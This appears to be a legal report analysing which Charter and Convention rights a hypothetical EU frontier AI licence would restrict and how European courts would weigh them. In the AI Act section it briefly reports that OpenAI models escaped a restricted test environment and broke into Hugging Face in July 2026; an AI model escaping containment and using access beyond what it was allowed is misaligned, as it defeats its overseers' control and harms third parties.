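# Fundamental rights restricted by frontier AI licensing, and their weight in European proportionality review

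## What AI licensing would restrict and how European courts review restrictions

A licensing rule forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. European states license medicines, banks and nuclear plants. Frontier AI licensing would extend this to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. It would bar companies from selling certain products, and engineers from publishing certain files, until the authority gave permission.

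Two texts protect the rights of people and companies in Europe to do many of these things. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) binds the EU institutions, and the member states when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court, applies the Charter and can annul EU legislation that breaches it. The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) binds the 46 states of the Council of Europe, a wider group that includes the United Kingdom. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the Convention.

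Most of the rights that a frontier licence would affect are not absolute. A public measure that restricts the exercise of a right is an interference, which is lawful if the authority behind it can justify it. The central requirement is proportionality, meaning that the restriction must be suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it and not excessive in relation to it. The result therefore depends as much on the details of the measure as on the danger it addresses.

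### A running example in four parts

The EU has no frontier licence, so the analysis needs an invented one. Imagine an EU regulation with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the elementary calculations that computers perform while a model learns. The figure is an illustration, not a recommendation. The regulation contains four measures:

- A market licence. A company needs permission before it offers a frontier model in the EU, whether as an app, through a paid connection for other businesses or as a download. The rule covers every model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.
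- A training licence. A developer needs permission before it begins a training run in the EU that will exceed 10^26 operations, even if it never means to sell the result.
- A capability limit. Nobody may build or offer a model that passes a stated level of dangerous ability, for example the ability to plan and carry out an attack on a power grid without expert help. No permission is available.
- A publication limit. Nobody may release the weights of a model above the threshold (the numbers that make up the trained model, with which anyone who has the hardware can run it), or publish training methods on an official list, without permission.

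A cluster of 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations. The training licence would therefore apply to organisations that can pay for a cluster of roughly that size, and hardly ever to a university department. The publication limit would affect more people, because a scientist who has never trained a large model can still write about how to train one. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same threshold to decide which developers owe transparency duties, but it does not require them to get permission first.

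### What the AI Act requires now

The law in force is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. A second regulation, the Digital Omnibus, amended it in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. But according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act's rules for those models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

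The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the running example. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition, or after learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk.

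Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises the duties that follow from that status. The provider must evaluate the model and test it adversarially, by making organised attempts to find its weak points and ways to misuse it. It must also assess and reduce the risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Releasing the model under an open licence does not lift these duties.

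The Commission can enforce the duties in escalating steps. It can demand information under Article 91 and evaluate the model itself under Article 92. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Article 93 also mentions withdrawal and recall. It words all of these measures as requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

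The Commission's AI Office took its first enforcement step on 29 August 2026, when it sent two sets of information requests, according to Mondaq. One set concerned safety, security and external evaluation, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the Commission to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

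None of this amounts to a licence, because a provider that has met its duties may release a model without approval. The Commission must act and give reasons if it objects. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the Act does not oblige a provider to hold a model back until an evaluation ends. Under the market licence, the product stays off the market while the authority's decision is pending.

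Training and internal use largely escape the Act. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that internal research models and testing before a market launch generally fall outside its scope, so that an incident in a controlled test environment may fall through the framework. One such incident has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a New York Times finding that the breach fell into a murky area for enforcement for exactly this reason. (A separate exclusion, for models developed solely for scientific research, matters for the freedom of science.)

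Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, is more confident. Arab48 reports that she said the rules cover the life cycle of models. Both positions can be right. A company that intends to sell a model in the EU has duties that extend to development, because Article 55 requires it to assess risks from development as well as use. But those duties may never begin if the company keeps the model for purely internal work.

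| Measure in the running example | Nearest rule in the AI Act | What the measure would add |
|---|---|---|
| Market licence | Duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risk; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | Release waits for a decision |
| Training licence | Duty to notify when training will pass 10^25 operations | Training waits for a decision, even for a model meant only for internal use |
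| Capability limit | Duty to reduce systemic risk, with no fixed ceiling on ability | A ceiling that no permission can lift |
| Publication limit | Open release is lawful, and systemic-risk duties continue | Weights and listed methods stay unpublished without permission |

The legal review described below applies to Commission decisions as well as to future laws, because the Charter already binds the Commission. A decision to take a model off the EU market would therefore need the same kind of justification as a licensing requirement.

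### Calls to slow down, September to December 2026

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). The phrase came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed that leading companies coordinate safety standards and limits. Von der Leyen's two main reasons were that coming models would allow hacking on a new scale and that models were beginning to help build their own successors. She offered modest measures in response. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, these were joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluation and early warning,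 and a meeting with the laboratories, for which she gave no date.

Members of the Parliament had mixed reactions. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports sceptics' objection that most leading developers are based outside Europe. This objection is weaker against a market licence, which binds an American company that wants European customers, than against a training licence limited to the EU, which would not cover that company's training in the United States.

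Later statements did not settle the EU's direction on AI regulation. At the end of September the Commission had not yet decided whether to regulate more, given the possible costs if other countries did not follow, according to an account summarised by Uuk. On 22 October the Parliament debated global AI governance. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes broad support for international cooperation but disagreement about rules at home. On 12 November the Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). The same month, heads of government met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI and put the subject on the agenda again for 5 February 2027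 (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*).

By 30 November von der Leyen was also arguing for more speed. She said that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and that "we need to speed up here" (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). The industrial AI blueprint she received that day lists certification of AI models among its conditions for success, but as a way to get AI into hospitals and factories faster (ioplus, *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI*, 2026). In a video message on 3 December, she asked for clear rules and human control without naming a new instrument (Calea Europeană, *Von der Leyen*). Public reporting up to that date shows no Commission proposal for a frontier licence or a cap on capability.

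The closest proposal to a capability limit came from outside the EU. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. If the UK passed such a law, a rights challenge would rest on the Convention, because the Charter no longer binds the UK.

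### The stages of review under Article 52(1)

Article 52(1) of the Charter sets the conditions for restricting a Charter right. The Court of Justice applied them in *Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (2013). Michael Schwarz had applied to the city of Bochum for a German passport but refused to give his fingerprints, which an EU regulation required member states to store in the document. The city rejected his application, he sued, and the German court asked the Court of Justice whether the regulation was valid. The Court held that taking and storing the prints interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and then considered whether the interference was justified.

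A restriction must be "provided for by law". The regulation in *Schwarz* easily met this condition because it ordered the fingerprinting itself. Beyond having a legal basis, the rule must let people foresee what it requires of them, and the law itself must define how far the restriction goes. A threshold in training operations suits these requirements well, because a developer can estimate the number before training starts. A limit based on "dangerous ability" would meet them less easily, because it would have to name the tests and scores that count for developers to know in advance what the authority will regard as dangerous.

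The restriction must also respect the essence of the right, the core that no aim can justify removing. Nobody in *Schwarz* claimed that fingerprinting violated this core, and the Court rarely finds that a measure does. It did in *Schrems* (2015), which concerned legislation that gave public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications. If a measure destroys the essence of a right, the court rejects it without weighing the reasons for it.

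Next, the court examines the restriction's aim. The Charter accepts objectives of general interest that the EU recognises, as well as the protection of other people's rights. Preventing passport fraud and illegal entry into the EU qualified in *Schwarz*, and preventing mass-casualty attacks would qualify too. Few laws fail this test. But the restriction must "genuinely" meet its objective, so a safety licence whose real purpose was to shield European developers from American competitors would probably fail.

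A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim. Schwarz objected that fingerprint matching makes mistakes. The Court replied that the method did not have to be wholly reliable, as long as it significantly reduced the likelihood of accepting the wrong person. By the same reasoning, a frontier licence need not stop every dangerous model, but it must address the danger that the legislator invokes. The July breach of Hugging Face came from models under test, and a market licence does not cover a model that nobody is offering for sale. A legislator could cite that incident to argue for controls on training or internal testing, but would need other evidence to justify the market licence.

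Many restrictions fail at the necessity stage, where the court considers whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. In *Schwarz*, the only real alternative before the Court was iris scanning, which it found less mature and more expensive. The Court also took account of safeguards, namely that the fingerprints stayed in the passport and that the regulation gave no legal basis for a central database. The obvious alternative to a frontier licence is the AI Act as it stands, so the legislator would have to explain why the existing power to withdraw a model after release is not enough. This is easy to explain for published weights, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It is harder to explain for a model that runs only on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch it off.

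A restriction is at legal risk if the preparatory record doesn't show that its drafters considered less intrusive alternatives, even when those alternatives turn out to be poor. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the Court struck down EU rules on publishing the names of individuals who received farm subsidies because nothing showed that the Council and the Commission had considered less intrusive ways to publish the information.

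Balancing comes last and compares the burden on the right with the importance of the aim. A suitable and necessary measure can still fail if it burdens the right too heavily for what it achieves. In *Schwarz* the Court upheld the regulation after discussing necessity, without a separate section on balancing. The Court often does its balancing within the other stages in this way. Some scholars make the comparison explicit by giving each side a numerical score.

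### The Convention's test and its link to the Charter

The Convention has no general clause like Article 52(1). Its Articles 8 to 11, which protect private life, religion, expression and assembly, each set their own conditions for interference. The interference must have a basis in law, pursue one of the aims listed in the article, such as public safety or the prevention of crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The First Protocol to the Convention protects property in different terms, and there the Strasbourg court looks for a fair balance between the general interest and the owner's.

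In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), a case about an English ban on a book for schoolchildren, the Strasbourg court held that a measure is "necessary" only if it meets a "pressing social need". This standard is stricter than useful or desirable but less strict than indispensable. *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979) added two requirements that the court still applies. The interference must be proportionate to its legitimate aim, and the authorities must give relevant and sufficient reasons for it. The Strasbourg court makes a single overall judgment about much of what the Court of Justice separates into suitability, necessity and balancing, and it puts less emphasis on finding the least restrictive alternative.

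Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may protect it more strongly. The official Explanations to the Charter, which courts must take into account, list freedom of expression and the right to property among the corresponding rights. An EU limit on publication would therefore have to meet Strasbourg's standards for expression as well as the conditions of Article 52(1). The freedom to conduct a business has no direct counterpart in the Convention, so courts review limits on it mainly under the Charter's own conditions.

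The link also affects a challenger's choice of court. The EU is not a party to the Convention, so nobody can sue it in Strasbourg, but a developer could sue a member state there if a national authority refused it a training licence. If EU law left that authority no discretion, the Strasbourg court would presume that the EU's system had adequately protected the developer's rights, and would step in only if the protection was manifestly deficient. It established that presumption in *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005). A company challenging the EU regulation itself would do better in Luxembourg, usually through a reference from a national court, as happened with Schwarz's passport.

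### What makes review strict or lenient

Courts apply these stages more strictly in some cases than in others. The leading statement is in paragraph 47 of *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), where the Court of Justice said that the legislature's discretion may be limited depending on factors including the area concerned, the nature of the right, the nature and seriousness of the interference, and its purpose. The case concerned an EU directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep data about practically everyone's communications for between six months and two years, so that the police could use it against serious crime. The Court reviewed the directive strictly because the data revealed so much about private life and because the directive covered nearly the whole population. It accepted that retention was suitable for fighting crime, but declared the directive invalid because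 its rules did not limit the interference to what was strictly necessary.

*Fedesa* (1990), which predates the Charter, is at the lenient end. Manufacturers and distributors of veterinary medicines challenged an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, arguing that the science did not support it. The Court upheld the ban, holding that the legislature had wide discretion in agricultural policy and that only a "manifestly inappropriate" measure would be unlawful. The choice of standard can decide a case. Under lenient review, a challenger has to show that the legislature made an obvious mistake, while under strict review the legislature has to defend the breadth of each rule and the safeguards around it.

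The Strasbourg court reaches a similar result through the margin of appreciation, the discretion it leaves to national authorities. It held in *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), which the Court of Justice cited in paragraph 47, that the margin narrows where the right is crucial to a person's enjoyment of intimate or key rights, and widens where European states do not agree on how important an interest is or how best to protect it. European states do not yet agree on how to control frontier AI, which supports a wider margin.

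In the running example, some factors favour lenient review and others favour strict review. Regulating a fast-moving technology requires complex technical predictions, and courts usually give legislators latitude with those. But the measures differ in how seriously they interfere with rights. A market licence that delays a commercial launch by six weeks interferes less than a capability limit that no permission can lift, and a rule against publishing a training method affects expression as well as trade. A court would assess each measure and each right separately, so one article of the regulation could pass under lenient review while another, with the same aim and supporting evidence, failed under strict review.

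## Listing the rights and the people who hold them

The list of affected rights should be complete before anyone starts weighing, because a right that is missing from it gets no weight. The easiest way to draw it up is to write down, for each measure, who can no longer do what and for how long, and then look up which article of the Charter or the Convention protects each act. Under the market licence, for example, a developer cannot sell its new model in the EU while the authority decides, and a translation company in Lyon that wanted to build on that model has to keep using an older one.

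Recital 48 of the AI Act lists rights that AI systems may harm, such as non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. It refers to 17 rights, according to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025). The freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of science are not among them, although a licence would restrict both.

### Who can invoke which right

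Most Charter rights belong to "everyone", and the courts read that word as including companies wherever the right can apply to them. A company that develops models can invoke the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), property (Article 17), freedom of expression (Article 11) and equal treatment (Article 20). The Convention's article on property covers "every natural or legal person". Neves (2023), in *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, argues that writing on AI regulation neglects companies as holders of rights, and that their size or power is no reason to deny them that status. Size may still matter later, when a court considers how much a delay harms a company with billions in revenue.

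A developer does not need a seat in the EU to invoke Article 16. The EU courts have heard many foreign companies in disputes over sanctions. *European Court of Justice Allows Third Countries to Challenge EU Restrictive Measures* (2022) lists such cases, including those of the Russian oil company Rosneft and the Iranian bank Refah Kargaran. Some of these companies have won. The General Court (the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg) annulled the measures against another Iranian bank, Bank Mellat, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Council's appeal, as Counsel's *European Council v Bank Mellat* records. An American laboratory that sells in Europe could therefore invoke Article 16 against the market licence. The running example does not restrict a laboratory that trains in Texas and sells nothing in the EU.

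Researchers employed by a laboratory hold their own rights to expression, to scientific research (Article 13) and to a chosen occupation (Article 15). The publication limit binds them personally, because it forbids "anyone" to release listed methods. If the employer's own confidentiality clause keeps a paper unpublished, the Charter offers much less help, since its duties fall mainly on public authorities. Lewis and colleagues report that the Court of Justice has so far considered only four Charter provisions for direct effect, which lets individuals rely on a provision without further legislation. The Court accepted direct effect for three and rejected it for one, and the freedom of science was not among the four.

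University researchers hold the same rights, and Article 13 adds that "academic freedom shall be respected". They may also be regulated like companies. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) finds arguments that the AI Act covers the use and dissemination of research outputs, despite its research exemptions. The European Court of Human Rights accepts applications from individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations, so a state university without enough independence from the government cannot apply, although its professors can.

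Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights for others to download, fall into different legal categories. A company that gives its weights away and sells hosting has a business interest under Article 16. A volunteer who earns nothing from the release would rely mainly on Articles 11 and 13. Volunteers often work under pseudonyms, so having to give their names to get permission would also affect their privacy.

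Article 13 of the Charter protects artists. The Convention has no separate article on art, so it protects them under Article 10, on expression. Hardly any artists train frontier models, so licensing would mostly affect them as users, for instance when a film-maker loses access to a video model that the authority has not yet approved.

Businesses that build on models have the same freedom under Article 16 as the developers, and there are far more of them. In the running example, a software company that adapts a frontier model for hospitals needs no licence, but its product depends on somebody else's licence. Ordinary users can rely on Article 11, which protects receiving information as well as giving it. This protection is weaker than a right to a particular product, and courts will ask what alternatives the user had.

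An AI system holds none of these rights. EU law recognises natural and legal persons, and no EU legislation has made an AI system either. The Convention's list of possible applicants does not include AI systems. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but in a 2020 resolution on liability Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality. The list of rights-holders' interests therefore includes a developer's interest in training or releasing a model and a person's interest in reading what it produces, but not any interest the model itself may have in being trained or released.

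### Matching the measures to the rights

In the table below, an effect is direct if the rule binds the right holder, and a side effect if the right holder loses something because the rule binds someone else. A side effect can be the larger burden, for example when one licence is refused and thousands of businesses are left without a model.

| Measure | Direct effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market licence | Business (Art. 16): developers in and outside the EU. Expression and science (Arts. 11 and 13): people who want to offer the model as a download | Business: companies that build on the model. Receiving information (Art. 11): users. Arts (Art. 13): artists who would work with it |
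| Training licence | Business: companies that train. Science: researchers who need the run. Property (Art. 17): owners of the chips. Privacy and data protection (Arts. 7 and 8): customers of computing services, if the law has them identified | Occupation (Art. 15): staff hired for the run. Business: cloud companies that lose the order |
| Capability limit | Business and science: everyone who builds models. Property: owners of an existing model that passes the limit | Occupation: specialists whose line of work ends. Business and receiving information: companies and users who would have had the model |
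| Publication limit | Expression and science: people who want to release weights or listed methods. Business: companies that depend on open release | Science: researchers who would have studied the weights. Business and arts: those who would have adapted them |
| All four | Equal treatment (Art. 20): anyone whom the rule covers while it spares a comparable person | |

Business, property, science and expression account for most of the table. Drafters more often miss the other rights in it.

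Article 15 gives everyone the right "to engage in work and to pursue a freely chosen or accepted occupation". It is easy to overlook here because of how summaries of the AI Act classify it. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), which matches the rights in the Act to Charter articles, lists Article 15 under workers' rights, with fair working conditions and collective bargaining. Someone using that table would think of employees whom AI may harm, and might forget the engineers who make it. In the running example, the effect on these engineers is indirect. It would become direct if the legislator added background checks for everyone with access to a frontier model's weights, because any individual who failed the check would be excluded from the job.

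Enforcing the training licence could restrict privacy. The authority can only apply the licence if it learns about large training runs, and many developers rent their chips, so a legislator may order computing services to identify their customers. The US Commerce Department proposed such a duty for foreign customers in January 2024. Names, payment details and records of use are personal data when the customer is an individual, so the duty would interfere with the rights in Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter and Article 8 of the Convention. Companies have less protection. In *Volker und Markus Schecke*, a case about farm subsidies, the Court of Justice held that a legal person can claim the protection of Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter only if its official title identifies a natural person.

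The burden depends on how many customers the duty covers. A student who rents eight of the chips described earlier would need about 990 years to reach 10^26 operations. If providers had to identify every customer, they would collect data about this student even though he could not breach the training licence. The data-retention directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* was too broad in the same way.

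Equal treatment means that the legislator must not treat comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. In *Arcelor* (2008), the Court of Justice applied this principle to the EU's system of tradable emission permits, which included steel producers but left out the chemical and aluminium industries. The Court agreed with Arcelor, a steel producer, that the industries were comparable, since all of them emitted greenhouse gases. It still upheld the scheme, because the system was new and the legislator could introduce it step by step. The chemical industry had so many installations that including them would have made the system hard to manage, and the aluminium industry emitted far less than the steel industry.

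A developer just above 10^26 operations could bring a similar complaint, pointing to a rival whose model has the same dangerous abilities but needed only 8 × 10^25. *Arcelor* suggests that the legislator may start with a simple threshold if it can explain why. That justification would weaken if tests kept finding equally dangerous models below the threshold and the legislator did not change it. In Strasbourg, the complaint would also have to concern another Convention right, because Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in relation to those rights.

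### What the Commission listed in 2021 and 2025

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it accepted in its explanatory memorandum that the proposal "imposes some restrictions" on the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of art and science (quoted on the Hannah Arendt Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* page). It justified these restrictions by overriding reasons of public interest, namely health, safety, consumer protection and the protection of other fundamental rights. It called them proportionate and limited to the minimum necessary to prevent serious safety risks and likely infringements of rights. It also said the transparency duties would not disproportionately affect intellectual property.

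The proposal was called "proportionate" mostly because of its limited scope. Its duties applied to high-risk uses, and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, explains that the draft did not intervene in the vast majority of AI systems. This reasoning only partly supports a frontier licence, which would also leave most developers alone but would be much stricter for the few it covered. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, providers certify their own compliance without waiting for an authority's approval.

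In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the amendments that became the Digital Omnibus. The fundamental-rights paragraph in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) is shorter than the one from 2021. It says that the AI Act restricts "certain rights and freedoms" and names the same two in a footnote. It repeats that the restrictions are proportionate and limited to the minimum necessary, but omits the public-interest reasons. It adds that the amendments should not change the Act's impact on rights, because they leave the scope of the regulated systems and the substantive requirements unchanged. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, there were no policy options that it could meaningfully compare.

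Between the two statements, the Parliament and the Council added rules on general-purpose models to the 2021 proposal. The 2025 paragraph calls the whole Act proportionate without separate reasoning about the models that a frontier licence would cover. Both texts also mention freedom of expression, privacy and data protection only as rights that the Act promotes. That description is understandable for rules about recruitment software, for example, but would be wrong for the publication limit, which forbids people to publish.

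Neither statement would bind a court. Neves argues, in relation to the 2021 proposal, that a legislator's assurance that its rules are balanced does not create a presumption that they respect the freedom to conduct a business. She thinks the draft might fail the necessity test without practical guidance and more exceptions, and she denies that urgency alone can justify a restriction. Copying the Commission's sentence into the preamble of a licensing law would therefore achieve little. The sentence would also be false if it said that requirements had not changed. Nor would the legislator have a case for skipping a comparison of options, since it could choose between a licence and stronger powers of withdrawal.

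### Two errors in drawing up the list

One error is to count a single burden several times. If a university group has to wait 90 days for permission to publish a model's weights, a challenger may argue that the law seriously violates freedom of expression, freedom of science and the right to education, but all three claims concern the same delay. The rights overlap by design. The official explanation of Article 13, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13*, derives the freedom of science primarily from the freedoms of thought and expression, and Eurac Research notes that it also overlaps with Article 10 (thought, conscience and religion) and Article 14 (education).

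A sign of double counting is that the same facts appear under each heading in slightly different words. One test is to delete an article from the list and see whether any person or blocked act disappears with it. If none does, the entry was a duplicate. The error matters most when someone scores the burdens numerically, because a burden of 4 listed under three rights is counted as 12.

The Court of Justice avoided this in *Deutsches Weintor* (2012), where a German wine cooperative wanted to advertise its wine as easily digestible, but EU law banned health claims for alcohol. The Court examined together the cooperative's freedom of occupation and its freedom to conduct a business. A second right should have its own entry when it covers a separate loss. If the university group also had a paying customer who left during the 90 days, the lost income would belong under Article 16.

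The opposite error is to leave out users because the law regulates only developers. A list with this error includes only costs and delays for applicants, and equates the number of people affected with the number of expected applications. Such a list would have missed the decisive burden in *Digital Rights Ireland*, where the duties fell on companies but the burden fell on their customers. The Commission's two statements contain a milder form of the error. They describe consumers and workers as people whom the AI Act protects, but leave out what these people lose when a product is late or never arrives.

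### Routes to court

Someone who holds a right cannot always get a court to hear a claim about it. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets people and companies ask the EU courts to annul an EU act, normally within two months. Member states can do so without showing any interest of their own, but a private applicant to whom the act is not addressed must usually show that it concerns them directly and individually. The Court of Justice has defined "individually" narrowly since *Plaumann* (1963), in which an importer of clementines failed because anybody could start importing them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but anybody with enough money could start, so their small number would probably not make them individually concerned.

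The Lisbon Treaty dropped the requirement of individual concern for "regulatory acts" that need no implementing measures. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), brought by Inuit groups and others against a ban on selling seal products, the Court held that this easier test does not cover legislation. A frontier regulation adopted by the Parliament and the Council would be legislation, so a laboratory would struggle to challenge it directly. The easier test might apply if the Commission later lowered the capability limit by a delegated act, since the new limit would bind developers without any further decision.

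Bank Mellat could sue because the Council had named it on a sanctions list. Foreign governments can sue as well. DeBandt's *Third States can challenge the legality of acts of the EU institutions* reports that in *Venezuela v Council* (2021) the Court let Venezuela seek annulment under the same conditions as a legal person. But the Council had adopted those sanctions outside the legislative procedure, so Venezuela benefited from the easier standing test for non-legislative acts. If the Commission refused a laboratory a licence, the laboratory could similarly challenge the refusal and argue in the same case, under Article 277 of the Treaty, that the regulation behind it is invalid.

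Users and downstream businesses have no such decision addressed to them, but a developer may try to raise their interests in its own case. When NSD, a Russian securities depository, challenged an asset freeze, it pleaded its customers' right to property along with its own, according to Mondaq's *Implications of the EU General Court Judgment in NSD v Council*. Such a plea puts the customers' losses before the judges, but the developer still decides which arguments to make and when to settle.

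These groups have a better chance in a national court. Under Article 267, a national court that doubts the validity of an EU act asks the Court of Justice, which alone can declare it invalid. The dispute may be between private parties. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), a dispute over Telekom's cancellation of the bank's contracts, a Hamburg court sent the Court questions about an EU regulation, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-124/20 / Judgment* page records. A hospital software company could similarly sue a supplier that withdrew a model because it lacked a licence, and argue that the licensing rule is invalid. This route is closed to people who have no genuine dispute, and the parties cannot force a lower court to refer. Under *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994), it is also closed to a developer that clearly could have sought annulment but missed the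 deadline.

An applicant can go to the Strasbourg court only after using the remedies available at home, and must apply within four months of the final decision. The applicant must also be a victim of the measure, and two Turkish cases show what this means for users. In *Akdeniz* (2014), the court rejected a man's complaint that Turkey had blocked two music websites, because he could easily listen to music elsewhere. In *Cengiz* (2015), he and two other law academics won their challenge to the blocking of YouTube, which they used actively in their work and had no equivalent for. A user of a frontier model would need to show a similar dependence on it.

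Even a clear victim can complain to the European Court of Human Rights only against a state, because the EU has not joined the Convention. In *Connolly* (2008), an official whom the Commission had dismissed over a book complained against what were then the EU's 15 member states, and the court rejected the application because none of them had taken part in the decision. If the Commission alone grants frontier licences, a developer it turns down will face the same obstacle. According to Lewis and colleagues, the EU is negotiating to join the Convention, which would remove that obstacle.

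## Freedom to conduct a business and the right to property

Under Article 16 of the Charter, people and companies are free to do business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". The Court of Justice reads this freedom as covering economic or commercial activity, freedom of contract and free competition. A developer waiting for a market licence loses some of all three, because it cannot sell the new model, sign supply contracts for it or use it to win customers from a rival. These losses all come from the same delay, so they count as one burden.

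*The origins and development of Article 16 of the Charter* (Hogan, 2024) recounts that no international human rights instrument had recognised the freedom to conduct a business before the Charter's publication in 2000. Early drafts protected only the freedom to pursue an occupation. Members of the drafting body associated with the centre-right European People's Party then secured a separate article. The drafters added the reference to Union and national law late in the process, after some members objected to recognising the freedom without conditions.

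That addition has made the right easier to limit. Most neighbouring articles say that "everyone has the right" to something, while Article 16 only recognises a freedom and ties it to existing law. The official explanation, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces, adds that businesses must exercise the freedom with respect for Union and national legislation. The Court has not taken this literally, which would leave the article without effect because any statute could set the limits of the freedom. It still applies the conditions of Article 52(1), but cites the wording as a reason to apply them leniently.

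### What the Court has allowed and where it has objected

The leading case is *Sky Österreich* (2013). Sky had bought exclusive rights to broadcast Europa League football in Austria. An EU directive required it to let other broadcasters use short extracts in their news programmes, and to charge them no more than the extra cost of providing access to its signal, which was practically nothing. The Court agreed that this interfered with Sky's freedom to conduct a business, but held that Article 16 permits "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest, and that the legislature could put the public's access to information above freedom of contract.

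Sky lost only the chance to charge for brief news clips, so the case alone does not show how heavy a burden Article 16 permits. In *McDonagh v Ryanair* (2013), Ryanair had refused to pay for the meals and accommodation of a passenger stranded by the 2010 volcanic ash cloud, and argued that unlimited duties of this kind would ruin airlines. The Court replied that consumer protection can justify even substantial economic harm to some companies. A frontier developer challenging a licence requirement under Article 16 would therefore need to show more than that the licence is expensive.

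The Court rarely finds that a rule threatens the essence of the freedom to conduct a business, but it did so in *Alemo-Herron* (2013). The London Borough of Lewisham had outsourced its leisure services, and the employees' contracts eventually passed to a private company called Parkwood. Those contracts tied pay to collective agreements for local government, which Parkwood had no part in negotiating. The Court held that member states could not enforce agreements concluded after the transfer against a company that was unable to take part in the negotiations. It reasoned that such a rule restricted the company's freedom of contract so much that it was liable to affect the essence of its freedom to conduct a business.

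The ruling has little to do with ordinary product regulation. It could matter if a licensing law required developers to follow whatever safety standards a private body later adopted, and that body excluded developers from its discussions. The comparison would be much weaker if developers had a right to be consulted.

*AGET Iraklis* (2016) is the closest case to a licence. Greek law required employers to notify a public authority of collective redundancies, and the authority could refuse permission if the employer and the workers' representatives did not agree. AGET Iraklis, a cement producer, wanted to close a plant with more than 200 jobs, and the authority refused. The Court assessed the permission requirement separately from the rules for applying it, and accepted the requirement in principle. The requirement left the essence of Article 16 intact because it regulated redundancies without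 banning them, and no milder measure was obviously as effective.

The Greek law failed because of its three criteria. The Court rejected "interests of the national economy" because purely economic aims cannot justify restricting a freedom guaranteed by the EU treaties. The other two, the situation of the company and conditions in the labour market, were related to legitimate aims but were too vague for employers to tell when the authority would refuse. The Court added that access to a judge did not solve this problem, since judges had no precise criteria to apply either.

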